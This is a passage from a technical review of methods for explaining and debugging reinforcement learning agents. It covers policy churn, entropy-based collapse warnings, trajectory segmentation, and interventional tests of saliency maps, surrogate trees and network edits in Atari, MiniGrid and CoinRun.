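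Elashkin and Grumberg applied it to Taxi, a game on a five-by-five grid in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They compared an untrained agent with checkpoints from halfway through training and from the end. In one state, the taxi is next to the passenger and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region contained 9 states with no obvious connection. The halfway checkpoint picked up the passenger, and its region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. The region still contained 3 states at the end of training.

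In a second state, the taxi has to drive to the passenger. Halfway through training, the agent drove the wrong way, and the region contained only the state itself, so any single change to the state altered the action. By the end, the agent drove the right way, and the region contained 125 of the game's 500 states. An explanation of the pickup made halfway through training would still have been broadly correct at the end, but an explanation of the driving would have described an action the agent no longer took.

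The size of a region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. A small region is expected for a pickup, which is right in only a few situations, but is a warning sign in ordinary driving. Elashkin and Grumberg found a region that was worryingly small in MiniGrid, where a PPO agent had to cross an empty room to a goal. In one state the agent moved forward, but the region contained only 2 states, and placing the agent one cell higher made it turn right. In another state, where the agent was lined up with a clear path ahead, the region for moving forward contained 16 states.

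These results cover only two Taxi states, at checkpoints far apart in training. If DQN agents churn in Taxi as they do in Atari, the region of one state could have been a momentary fluctuation. Repeating the search on several neighbouring checkpoints would show whether it was. The regions also include hypothetical situations that the agent may never reach. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test whether actions with small regions flip more often during training, as one might expect.

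### Entropy as a warning of collapse

Too little variety in a policy's actions can also be a problem. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(π | s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The entropy of a policy with four actions is about 1.39 when all four are equally likely, and about 0.17 when one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Sharpness is the opposite of entropy, and describes how strongly the policy concentrates on one action.

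Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, tracked entropy and sharpness in a PPO agent that learned to attack a simulated network of 500 computers. For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high and reward generally improved. Between about episodes 19 and 25, entropy fell almost to zero and sharpness rose, while reward was still improving. Reward then collapsed and did not recover. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's dominant action was always to connect to a Git server, which stores code.

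A developer watching entropy could have stopped this run before the reward curve showed a problem. However, the evidence comes from one PPO agent in one environment. Goel and colleagues describe the order of events as causal, but they did not intervene on entropy. To test the claim, they could have kept entropy high and checked whether reward still collapsed.

False alarms are also likely, because entropy normally falls when a policy learns a task well. Goel and colleagues themselves list falling entropy as a sign of successful convergence. Low churn is also ambiguous. When Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN on the game Freeway, two of the three runs collapsed to a score of zero, and both had much less churn than the successful run.

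In another experiment, Goel and colleagues found stronger evidence that a policy can change without a lasting drop in reward, because they caused the change themselves. They trained a DQN attacker on a network of 12 computers and disabled its best action partway through. The agent's temporal-difference error, which measures the gap between its value estimates and what it then experiences, rose about sevenfold. Reward dipped only briefly as the agent switched to other attacks. An explanation based on the disabled action would have become outdated with little sign of this on the reward curve.

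### Which explanations last longest

Before attributing a difference between two explanations to training, a developer has to know how much the explanation varies when the policy stays the same. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) measured this variation in Atari games for unstable directions, the small changes to the screen image that most quickly push a policy away from its preferred action. Korkmaz combined the directions from many states into one, then repeated the process with new episodes of the same policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between the two results was 0.99 in Freeway but 0.49 in Pong. Agreement of about 0.5 between two Pong checkpoints would therefore be no evidence that the policy had changed.

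Churn most affects explanations of single greedy actions, especially where two actions have nearly equal value, because one update can reverse the choice being explained. Explaining all or part of a trajectory draws on more actions, but they still all come from one checkpoint.

Behaviour measures averaged over many states are steadier than those taken from a single state. If a measure averages an action's probability over a fixed set of observations, it cannot change by more than the average W over that set. It changes less when the probability rises in some observations and falls in others. In the tailgating table, average W was 0.33, but the average probability of keeping speed or accelerating stayed at 0.2. Each observation has more effect on the average when the set is small. The highway collision measure uses six observations, so a complete reversal in one of them would move the score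 by a sixth.

Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints smooths out more of the churn. The checkpoints have to come from the same stage of training, since an average that covered both the highway agent's slow driving and its later speeding would not accurately describe either behaviour. A steady average does not show that the policy still acts for the same reasons, because the network can reach the same action through different internal steps. Its activations can also drift away from those a developer used to train a probe.

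## Experiments that divide trajectories into segments

Several research groups divide trajectories into segments, which are series of consecutive steps that they explain as one unit, because single actions are often too small to explain and whole trajectories too large. When the highway agent moves left, it may be starting to overtake or swerving away from a car ahead, and only the next few steps show which. An explanation of a full drive mixes long stretches of ordinary driving with the seconds before a crash. An algorithm that groups similar segments might also reveal a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

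*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023) traces an agent's decisions back to clusters of whole training trajectories rather than segments of them. In their reproducibility study, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) list as one of the paper's main claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state. But removing a trajectory removes every behaviour in it, so a drop in value cannot show which behaviour mattered.

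A walking robot's leg alternates between a stance phase, with the foot on the ground, and a swing phase, with the foot in the air. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) argues that the meaning of an action in such a cycle depends on the movements before and after it. A method that only ranks inputs by their influence on a single action leaves out this context.

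### How Rishav and colleagues find behaviours

*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds recurring behaviours in a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, first reads a sequence of up to 50 or 60 states and actions. For each step t, it produces a list of numbers, zₜ, that summarises that step and the ones before it.

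The method then replaces zₜ with the nearest entry in a codebook, a set of lists that the network learns during training:

q(zₜ) = the code cᵢ that minimises ‖zₜ − cᵢ‖²

A decoder predicts the following states from these codes, and training minimises

Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖² + α × L_vq

where ŝₜ is the predicted state. The term L_vq pulls the encoder's outputs and the codes towards each other, and α sets its weight. Two moments therefore tend to share a code when similar information helps to predict what happens next.

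One behaviour may cover several codes, so the next stage groups them. Rishav and colleagues build a graph in which each code is a node and codes i and j are connected with weight wᵢⱼ. They add the weights in the two directions, Sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ, and apply spectral clustering, which calculates the eigenvectors of the matrix D − S, where D holds the total weight at each node. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each code a position, with strongly connected codes close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts these positions into clusters. The largest gap between successive eigenvalues determines the number of clusters. Each cluster counts as one behaviour, and a segment is a series of consecutive steps whose codes belong to the same cluster.

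To explain a new action, Rishav and colleagues train one imitation model per cluster on that cluster's segments, and a separate policy on the whole dataset. They attribute the policy's action to the cluster whose model comes closest to it. With continuous actions, this is the cluster k that minimises the mean squared error

(1/d) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âₖ,ᵢ)²

where a is the policy's action, âₖ is the model's prediction and d is the number of components in the action. With discrete actions, it is the cluster that minimises the cross-entropy, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pₖ,ⱼ, between the policy's probabilities p and the model's probabilities pₖ. Suppose the policy turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. A model with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.53, and one with 0.2 and 0.8 scores 1.33, so the method attributes the action to the first model's cluster.

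There is always a closest model, so the method would label an entirely new fault as an existing behaviour. The match also doesn't show where the policy learned the action. To find out, a developer would have to remove that cluster's segments from the data, retrain the policy and see whether the action disappeared.

### The printed edge weight

The preprint gives the weight between two codes as

wᵢⱼ = Count(cᵢ → cⱼ) + λ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

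where Count is the normalised frequency with which code j follows code i, and λ sets the importance of the second term. Rishav and colleagues write that this term groups behaviours with similar representations. As printed, it does the opposite, because the weight grows with the distance between the codes and spectral clustering tries to keep heavily weighted connections intact.

For example, suppose two similar codes have a squared distance of 0.2 and follow each other with frequency 0.3, while two very different codes have a squared distance of 4 and a frequency of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the similar pair gets a weight of 0.4 and the different pair gets 2.1. Replacing the squared distance with a term that shrinks as distance grows, such as exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²), would give the similar pair a weight of 0.71 and the different pair 0.11, which fits the description.

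The formula could be a misprint, and it is unclear from the preprint whether the experiments used it as printed. Developers reimplementing the method should first check the weight in the released code, because the meaning of the reported λ values (0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 in the three environments) depends on which version of the formula was used.

### What the clusters contained

Rishav and colleagues used trajectories from partially trained agents, which had reached at most a third of the best performance. Their three environments were a MiniGrid maze with lava and two goals, the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

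| Environment | Codes | Clusters | Some of the behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 16 | 12 | Crossing lava, approaching a goal, running into a wall or obstacle |
| Seaquest | 128 | 10 | Refilling oxygen, moving left, firing at random from one place |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 10 | Preparing to jump, leaping forward, falling and recovering |

The cluster in which the MiniGrid agent runs into walls is the closest the study comes to finding unwanted behaviour. A developer could have discovered this fault without defining it in advance. However, Rishav and colleagues did not label the collisions independently, so the share that the cluster contains is unknown. Partially trained agents also hit walls often. A rarer fault contributes less to the prediction error that shapes the codebook, so it may never get its own code.

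The MiniGrid result is also weak evidence that the graph stage is useful. When 16 codes form 12 clusters, at least eight clusters must contain only one code, so most of the separation had already happened in the codebook. The graph stage merged far more codes in HalfCheetah, reducing 128 codes to 10 clusters, and there Rishav and colleagues report less distinct segments.

Rishav and colleagues judged the clusters mainly by looking at examples, which was not always reliable. The preprint's table labels one MiniGrid cluster "stuck at obstacle/wall", but the text uses the same cluster as an example of one whose meaning is hard to verify by eye. The table describes one HalfCheetah cluster as running on the hind legs, while a caption describes it as running on the front legs. They also tuned λ to produce clusters that people could interpret, so the clusters' readability is weaker evidence that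 the method works. The preprint describes attribution as highly accurate but gives no numbers to support this.

Rishav and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, which covers four environments, later in 2025. They report that their method does better on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence than methods that explain whole trajectories. None of these measures how many faults the method finds. The preprint's experiments did not include a planted fault to test this, unlike Nautiyal's experiments on attribution.

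Some clusters may also reflect where the agent was rather than how it acted. For instance, two policies that act differently at corners could both produce segments in the MiniGrid cluster "exploration around corners". *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) describes this problem in models meant to tell policies apart, which can rely on which states or actions are common in a trajectory and ignore how actions depend on states, π(a | s).

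### Too many segments or too few

Rishav and colleagues warn that clustering on transitions alone can split one behaviour into several clusters because of small variations (over-segmentation), or merge two distinct behaviours because the agent often moves between them (under-segmentation). Prediction error does not help a developer choose the right level of detail. In MiniGrid, codebooks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries all reached nearly the same error.

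Yasui and colleagues tried to choose the number of clusters automatically. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps from a trained HalfCheetah policy, projected the states into two dimensions and clustered them. They then picked the number of clusters, between 2 and 20, that made the next cluster easiest to predict. Their measure was the conditional entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of steps in cluster i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next step is in cluster j. This produced ten phases. For each phase they fitted an additive model, a readable surrogate in which every input makes its own separate contribution to the action. If a phase merges two movements, its surrogate describes a blend of two rules.

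This kind of merging improves the entropy score, where lower is better, because the next cluster is easier to predict when it is usually the same as the current one. If a robot stays in the same cluster 98 percent of the time and otherwise moves to one other cluster, the entropy is about 0.10. In a finer division, where each step leads to the expected next phase 80 percent of the time and to one other phase 20 percent of the time, it is 0.50.

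In a follow-up, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, acknowledge this flaw and replace entropy with a score that rewards leaving a cluster for a predictable destination:

C = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) × maxⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ

They also cluster on the current state as well as the current action, next state and next action, which separates similar postures that lead to different movements. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average number of clusters rose from 6.0 to 10.3 and C rose from 0.17 to 0.46. On the two-legged Walker2D, the average roughly doubled to 12.3 clusters, but C only rose from 0.007 to 0.023 because most steps still led to another step in the same cluster.

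The new score has the opposite bias, since it penalises long phases. In HalfCheetah, each phase lasted about one step under this method, so explaining a phase was little different from explaining a single action. The older method had a higher silhouette score, a common measure of how well separated clusters are, on both Ant and Walker2D. But the silhouette score tends to favour coarse divisions, so it does not settle which method is better either.

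### Other ways to choose boundaries

Change-point detection looks for moments when the statistics of a signal shift. The classic CUSUM method adds up deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose the highway car normally drives at 20 metres per second, the method ignores the first 1 metre per second of any deviation, and the threshold is 10. If the car speeds up to 24, the total grows by 3 at every step and the alarm comes at the fourth. A burst at that speed lasting only three steps would not trigger it. A lower threshold would catch the burst but also raise more false alarms from ordinary variation.

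A real change in the signal can be a poor place to divide a trajectory. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robot policies that produce several future actions from each input. A change-point may fall in the middle of such a group of actions, where researchers have no separate input to alter. The paper therefore divides trajectories only where the policy receives a new input.

Skill discovery divides demonstrations into recurring pieces, such as grasping or lifting, that a robot can reuse. According to *IMPACT-VLA*, these methods typically need repeated demonstrations or additional training. They are therefore better suited to finding habits than a fault that has appeared only once. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and Hu, 2026) keeps trajectories whole and assigns each to the imitation policy most likely to have generated it. This can separate trajectories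 from different agents in a mixed dataset, but a short fault in an otherwise normal trajectory would have little effect on the assignment.

A developer can also define the boundaries by hand. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, used milestones in a grid game where an agent collects fuel and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it. They labelled each step by the next milestone the agent reached, such as a particular fuel pod, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the positions on the grid. The tree was right 78 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives every label equal weight, was 44 percent. The tree therefore predicted common strategies much better than rare ones, which matters because faults are often rare. Acharya and colleagues also excluded failed episodes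 from this analysis, which would remove many of the trajectories that a developer looking for faults most needs to see.

Policy graphs also use descriptions chosen by people. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) turn each state into a set of simple statements, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is near the middle". Each distinct set of statements becomes a node. An edge records an action, the node it leads to and how often the agent makes that transition. A path through the graph describes a stretch of behaviour.

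Researchers can also run the graph as a surrogate policy to check how faithfully it reproduces the agent's behaviour. In Cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole for 200 steps, the original agent succeeded in 78.7 percent of episodes and the graph in 78.2 percent. Random actions never succeeded. However, the correlation between the two policies' cart movements was only 0.26, so they balanced the pole in different ways despite their similar success rates. The choice of statements also matters. In a cooperative cooking game, Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that statements about the other player were crucial for reproducing the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a graph with no statement about touching walls could not have revealed the MiniGrid agent's collisions.

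### Noise within a segment

Noise can give the same behaviour different codes. Rishav and colleagues explain that each code depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one, so small earlier differences can change it. The graph stage is meant to correct this by putting the variants in one cluster, but the researchers report that frequent or noisy transitions still made the segments less distinct in HalfCheetah. This is not surprising if behaviours there change at almost every step, as in the follow-up by Yasui and colleagues.

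Even a low error rate breaks up many segments. If each step has an independent 2 percent chance of getting a wrong label, about a third of 20-step segments will contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). A developer who counts segments would then find more and shorter behaviours than the policy produced.

Setting a minimum segment length removes most stray labels. The developer might require five consecutive steps before accepting a new segment and merge anything shorter into its neighbour. However, this also deletes real behaviours that are brief, and an agent may need only two or three steps to cross lava or hit a wall. A safer approach is to keep a list of the short segments that the rule removes and check whether the same label recurs in similar situations. If it does, it probably marks a real behaviour, since random errors should be scattered.

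### Segments that are too short

A segment with clear boundaries can still contain too little evidence to identify the agent's goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its movements. Because the early part of a path fits several explanations, the model also uses the same agent's earlier behaviour and what it has learned about agents' preferences to choose between them. In CoinRun, even whole trajectories fitted two different goals.

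The same limit applies to estimates of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose that an unwanted behaviour takes up 5 percent of a policy's steps. If steps are independent, a 20-step segment misses it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Over 200 steps, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Neighbouring steps are rarely independent, however, because a car that is tailgating now will probably be tailgating a moment later. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is ρ, and it fades geometrically with distance, the standard error grows by a factor of about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.8 the factor is 3.

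| | Independent steps | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 20-step segment misses the behaviour | 36% | 78% |
| Length needed to bring that chance below 5% | 59 steps | About 295 steps |
| Standard error of the rate over 200 steps | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures in the last column assume a behaviour that starts with probability 0.01 at each step and, once started, continues with probability 0.81. The behaviour therefore comes in bursts of about five steps with long gaps between them, and most short segments fall in a gap. The 200 correlated steps contain about as much information as 22 independent ones.

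Comparing two checkpoints is harder still. If the rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent and the correlation stays the same, the standard error of the difference between two 200-step samples is about 7.9 points, which is larger than the 5-point increase. To detect this change, a developer needs many more steps, preferably from separate episodes, because neighbouring segments from one episode add less information than the same number of independent segments.

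### Segments whose labels change

Labels can also change even if the policy stays the same. Yasui and colleagues found ten phases in HalfCheetah in their first study, but 8.0 ± 1.8 when they applied the same method over ten seeds in the follow-up. Their revised method found 7.7 ± 2.0 phases in HalfCheetah and 12.3 ± 5.3 in Walker2D, where the search allowed at most 20. A single run of the Walker2D analysis could therefore have found seven phases or seventeen.

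Finding the same number of clusters on every seed does not show that a segmentation is reliable either. The older method found six clusters in Ant on every seed, but the transitions between them were much less regular than those found by the revised method. Two runs can also produce the same number of clusters but assign different steps to them.

Comparing the labels step by step is more informative. A developer can keep the trajectories fixed, repeat the segmentation with new seeds and slightly different settings, and calculate how well the results agree. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one run may correspond to cluster 7 in another. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem by measuring how often two runs agree on whether a pair of steps belongs in the same cluster, with a correction for chance.

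Large clusters dominate any overall score, so a suspected fault needs a separate comparison. Suppose two runs each assign 50 of 1,000 steps to a wall-collision cluster but share only 10 of those steps. Their labels of "collision" or "no collision" match on 92 percent of all steps, but on only 11 percent of the 90 steps that at least one run assigns to the cluster.

As another test, the developer can add slight noise to the recorded states, or start each 50-step window a few steps later, and count how many labels change. Shifting the windows would be useful for the HalfCheetah cluster that Rishav and colleagues describe as the initial states of a sequence. Such a cluster might represent how the robot starts to run, or it might only reflect how little history the encoder has at the start of a window.

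When the labels differ between two checkpoints, the cause may be policy churn or a retrained encoder. Applying the same encoder and clusters to both checkpoints rules out the retrained encoder, but an old codebook has no entry for a behaviour that appears later in training. If the distance from zₜ to its nearest code grows over a stretch of steps, the developer should inspect that stretch instead of trusting the label.

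### Testing segments on new trajectories

Agreement between runs shows that a segmentation is repeatable, but two runs can make the same mistake. A developer can check the cluster descriptions by writing them from some trajectories and testing them on others. People who have not seen the cluster labels would assign the descriptions to segments from the second set, and the developer would count how often their choices matched the algorithm's. Each trajectory has to stay entirely in one set, because neighbouring steps are so similar that splitting a trajectory would make the test too easy.

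*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) reports a related experiment with agents that declare a hypothesis before acting on it. The researchers deleted the declarations and asked an independent model to match each block of actions to the right hypothesis from the same trajectory. Across 221 blocks, the model did 2.18 times as well as chance. When it had twelve hypotheses to choose from, it was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Simple word matching accounted for about half of the gain over chance.

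To test whether the boundaries themselves mattered, the researchers also divided 374 trajectories into equal-length blocks and had the same model score both versions. On the declared blocks, the model's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than word matching's. The paper concludes that a declared boundary groups actions that fit one explanation. This is useful evidence that the declared blocks are coherent, but an agent's stated hypothesis may not be its real reason for acting, and an agent could leave unwanted actions out of its declarations.

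Planting a known fault would test detection more directly. A developer could make the MiniGrid agent drive into a wall on 5 percent of steps, run the segmentation without revealing which steps those are, and count how many of them fall into a single cluster and how many other steps that cluster contains. Repeating the test at 1 percent, and with bursts of different lengths, would show how rare or brief a fault can be before the method fails to detect it.

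## Experiments that check explanations of small agents by intervention

If an explanation of an agent's behaviour is right, changing the factors it names should affect the behaviour as predicted. Suppose a developer thinks that the highway agent accelerates because it ignores the car ahead. Deleting that car from the simulator should then make no difference. If the agent behaves differently without it, the explanation is wrong. Simulators suit these tests because researchers can return to the same state many times and change one thing each time. They can also intervene on the agent's actions or network instead of the environment.

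### Testing saliency maps

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* offered saliency maps as a way to see "whether agents are making decisions for the right or wrong reasons". With its blurring method, the saliency of screen patch p is

S(p) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ and z′ₐ are the scores that the network gives action a on the original and blurred screens, before it converts scores into probabilities.

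For example, a network might score the actions up, stay and down at 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1, 1 and 1, the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Blurring another patch might change them to 3, 1 and −1, which also gives 1. The ball raised the score for up and the other patch lowered it, but the map shows both in the same colour. In studies, people often misjudge how the agent uses what the map highlights.

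In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent shot at a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy.

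Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They trained agents on two Atari games with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together, and used versions of the games in which they could move individual objects. Unlike blurring, moving an object produces a screen that the game could show, so the network's response may be a better guide to how it normally works.

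The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A famous strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. The saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to follow the tunnel if the explanation was right. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the map was not good evidence that it does.

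The other two explanations came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, so the agent might have been using the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. Reward fell by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map had correctly highlighted something the agent depended on, but the strength of the saliency barely predicted how much a change would reduce reward.

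Watching the maps also gave the researchers the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient, which would fit an agent that spots nearby enemies to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, and its direction varied. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. The impression was mistaken, and recorded data would have been enough to reject it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and experiments to test them.

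### Later tests

A saliency map can also fail because it depends too little on what the agent has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five methods on DQN agents for four games. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals over 1,000 states per game. Randomising the output layer had less effect on maps made by blurring parts of the input than on maps made by a very similar method that covers patches instead. The output layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a map that barely changes when that layer is randomised gives little information about why the agent prefers one action to another.

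In a second test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole screen, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the saliency map is accurate, the agent's support for its original action should return quickly. The methods' results differed considerably depending on whether the researchers measured the value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action. A map that mainly shows why the agent expects to win is therefore unreliable for a developer who wants to know why it turned left.

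Both of these studies tested fully trained agents. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed saliency through training. They added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged the totals over 50 fixed screens. Because the screens stayed the same, any change in the totals between checkpoints had to come from the network, and differences between screens could not be mistaken for learning.

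Beylier and colleagues accept that such totals can't establish whether the agent uses an object, so they combined them with behavioural tests. In Breakout, for example, they recoloured the bricks and altered the score display to see how agents trained with different algorithms coped. They report that the combination exposed unintended strategies that the reward produced in a custom version of Pong, and agents in simulations of the human body that relied too heavily on redundant senses. A developer could calculate the totals at every checkpoint and run the behavioural tests only when the totals shift.

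### The Pong shortcut

Pong provides the clearest case of a fault that a saliency map fails to reveal. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are almost always at nearly the same height, and an agent can find the ball by watching the opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

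A modified game called LazyEnemy exposes this shortcut. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. This wouldn't affect an agent that watched the ball or make the game harder for a human, but the trained agents play worse. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) calls the shortcut undetectable because an agent that uses it in the ordinary game still chooses the correct actions and reaches the maximum score. Giving the agent a list of objects instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem, because the opponent and the ball still move together.

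Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in 17 Atari games, using about 30 modifications that mostly made the games easier. In one, the cars on the road the player must cross stand still. Every type of agent they tested, including those trained with DQN, PPO and IMPALA, performed worse overall, although IMPALA's average stayed above the expert human level. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games and a modified version of each, to check that the changes did not make the games harder for humans.

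A drop in score is weaker evidence when nobody predicted its cause. If an agent fails when the cars are stationary, it depended on something that the change removed. It might have been timing its moves to the traffic, or it might just respond badly to unfamiliar screens. LazyEnemy is more informative because it changes the specific factor in the proposed explanation.

### Editing a readable copy of the agent

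Researchers can also test the same explanation by changing the policy instead of the game. This is hard in a neural network but easy in a surrogate policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which converts an agent into a short Python program.

The method describes each Atari screen as a list of object coordinates. The original agent plays first, and the method fits a decision tree to predict the agent's actions. The tree then plays, and the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reaches. The method adds these examples to the old ones and fits another tree, which therefore also learns from the unfamiliar states that the previous tree's mistakes led to. Kohler and colleagues fitted ten trees this way, collecting 10,000 steps for each, and kept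 the one that played best.

Each branch of the tree tests a coordinate or the difference between two coordinates, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. No tree restricted to single coordinates came close to the original agents' Atari scores, but 64-node trees that also used differences matched or beat those scores on six of eight games.

The Pong program was short enough to read, and one of its six tests used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced that variable with the ball's height. The edited program did equally well in the ordinary game and no longer got worse in LazyEnemy. Earlier researchers had corrected the shortcut by hiding the opponent and retraining the agent, but this repair needed no retraining.

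In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, and the manual describes the aim as rescuing divers. The game rewards killing enemies but not picking up individual divers, so the trained agent did not bring collected divers back to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added a line at the start of the program that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver. The edited program rescued at least one diver in 98.5 percent of games, compared with 18.6 percent for the original agent.

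The Pong edit is a better test of an explanation than the Seaquest edit, although the Seaquest result is more dramatic. The new Seaquest line overrides the rest of the program, so it would probably have worked even if the tree had been a poor copy of the agent. In Pong, reading the program led to the specific prediction that performance in LazyEnemy depended on one variable, and changing that variable confirmed it.

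### When the copy differs from the original

The Pong edit confirmed how the tree worked, but the neural network may have worked differently. The heights of the opponent and the ball had a correlation of 99.9 percent, so either one predicts the network's actions almost equally well. A tree copied from a network that uses the ball's height could therefore test the opponent's height instead, giving it a shortcut that the original agent never had. A tree that tests the ball's height could also conceal a network's reliance on the opponent. Measuring fidelity in the ordinary game would not show which height the network uses, because both trees would take nearly the same actions there. The evidence that the networks share the shortcut comes from testing them directly in LazyEnemy.

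A high fidelity score can also be misleading when a fault is rare. Suppose a tree agrees with the original policy in 97 percent of 10,000 states, and the policy shows a fault in 100 of the 10,000. The 300 states where the tree disagrees could include all 100 faulty ones, in which case the tree would show no sign of the fault. A tree with the same score could also show a fault in as many as 300 states when the policy has none.

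Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, studied a traffic-light agent that sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while cars were queuing in others. They used VIPER to make a decision tree that imitated the agent. The tree earned more reward than the agent and made the mistake much less often. The tree might be a better controller, but a developer who inspected it instead of the agent would have underestimated how often the agent made the mistake.

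Agents with complex behaviour are harder to copy well. INTERPRETER failed on two simulated walking robots, and in Tennis no tree with 16 to 64 nodes matched the original agent. Kohler and colleagues did better in Tennis by fitting one tree for each side of the net, which suggests that a single small tree had been blending two strategies.

### Editing the network itself

Editing the original network avoids relying on a copy that may behave differently. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) took this approach with a PPO agent that had played CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The paper reduced the activations from one layer of the network to a few features, several of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. It then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the agent's prediction of success.

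To check these labels, the researchers edited the network's weights to make one version of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. If the labels were right, each edited agent should have collided more often with the hazard it could no longer detect, and about as often as before with the others. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

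| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The results fit the predictions well. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, possibly because enemies in CoinRun can change direction. The last row allows a check that few studies include. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised them by about 12, or 39 percent as much. The agent therefore had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found. Repeating the edit raised its effect to only about 50 percent of that from invisible buzzsaws before it began to damage other abilities. A developer who tried to remove an unwanted behaviour by editing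 one feature could leave much of it in place.

The features also showed that coins influenced the agent's prediction of success, but not that the agent was trying to reach them. Testing this second claim requires moving the coins, as Langosco and colleagues later did with their own agents.

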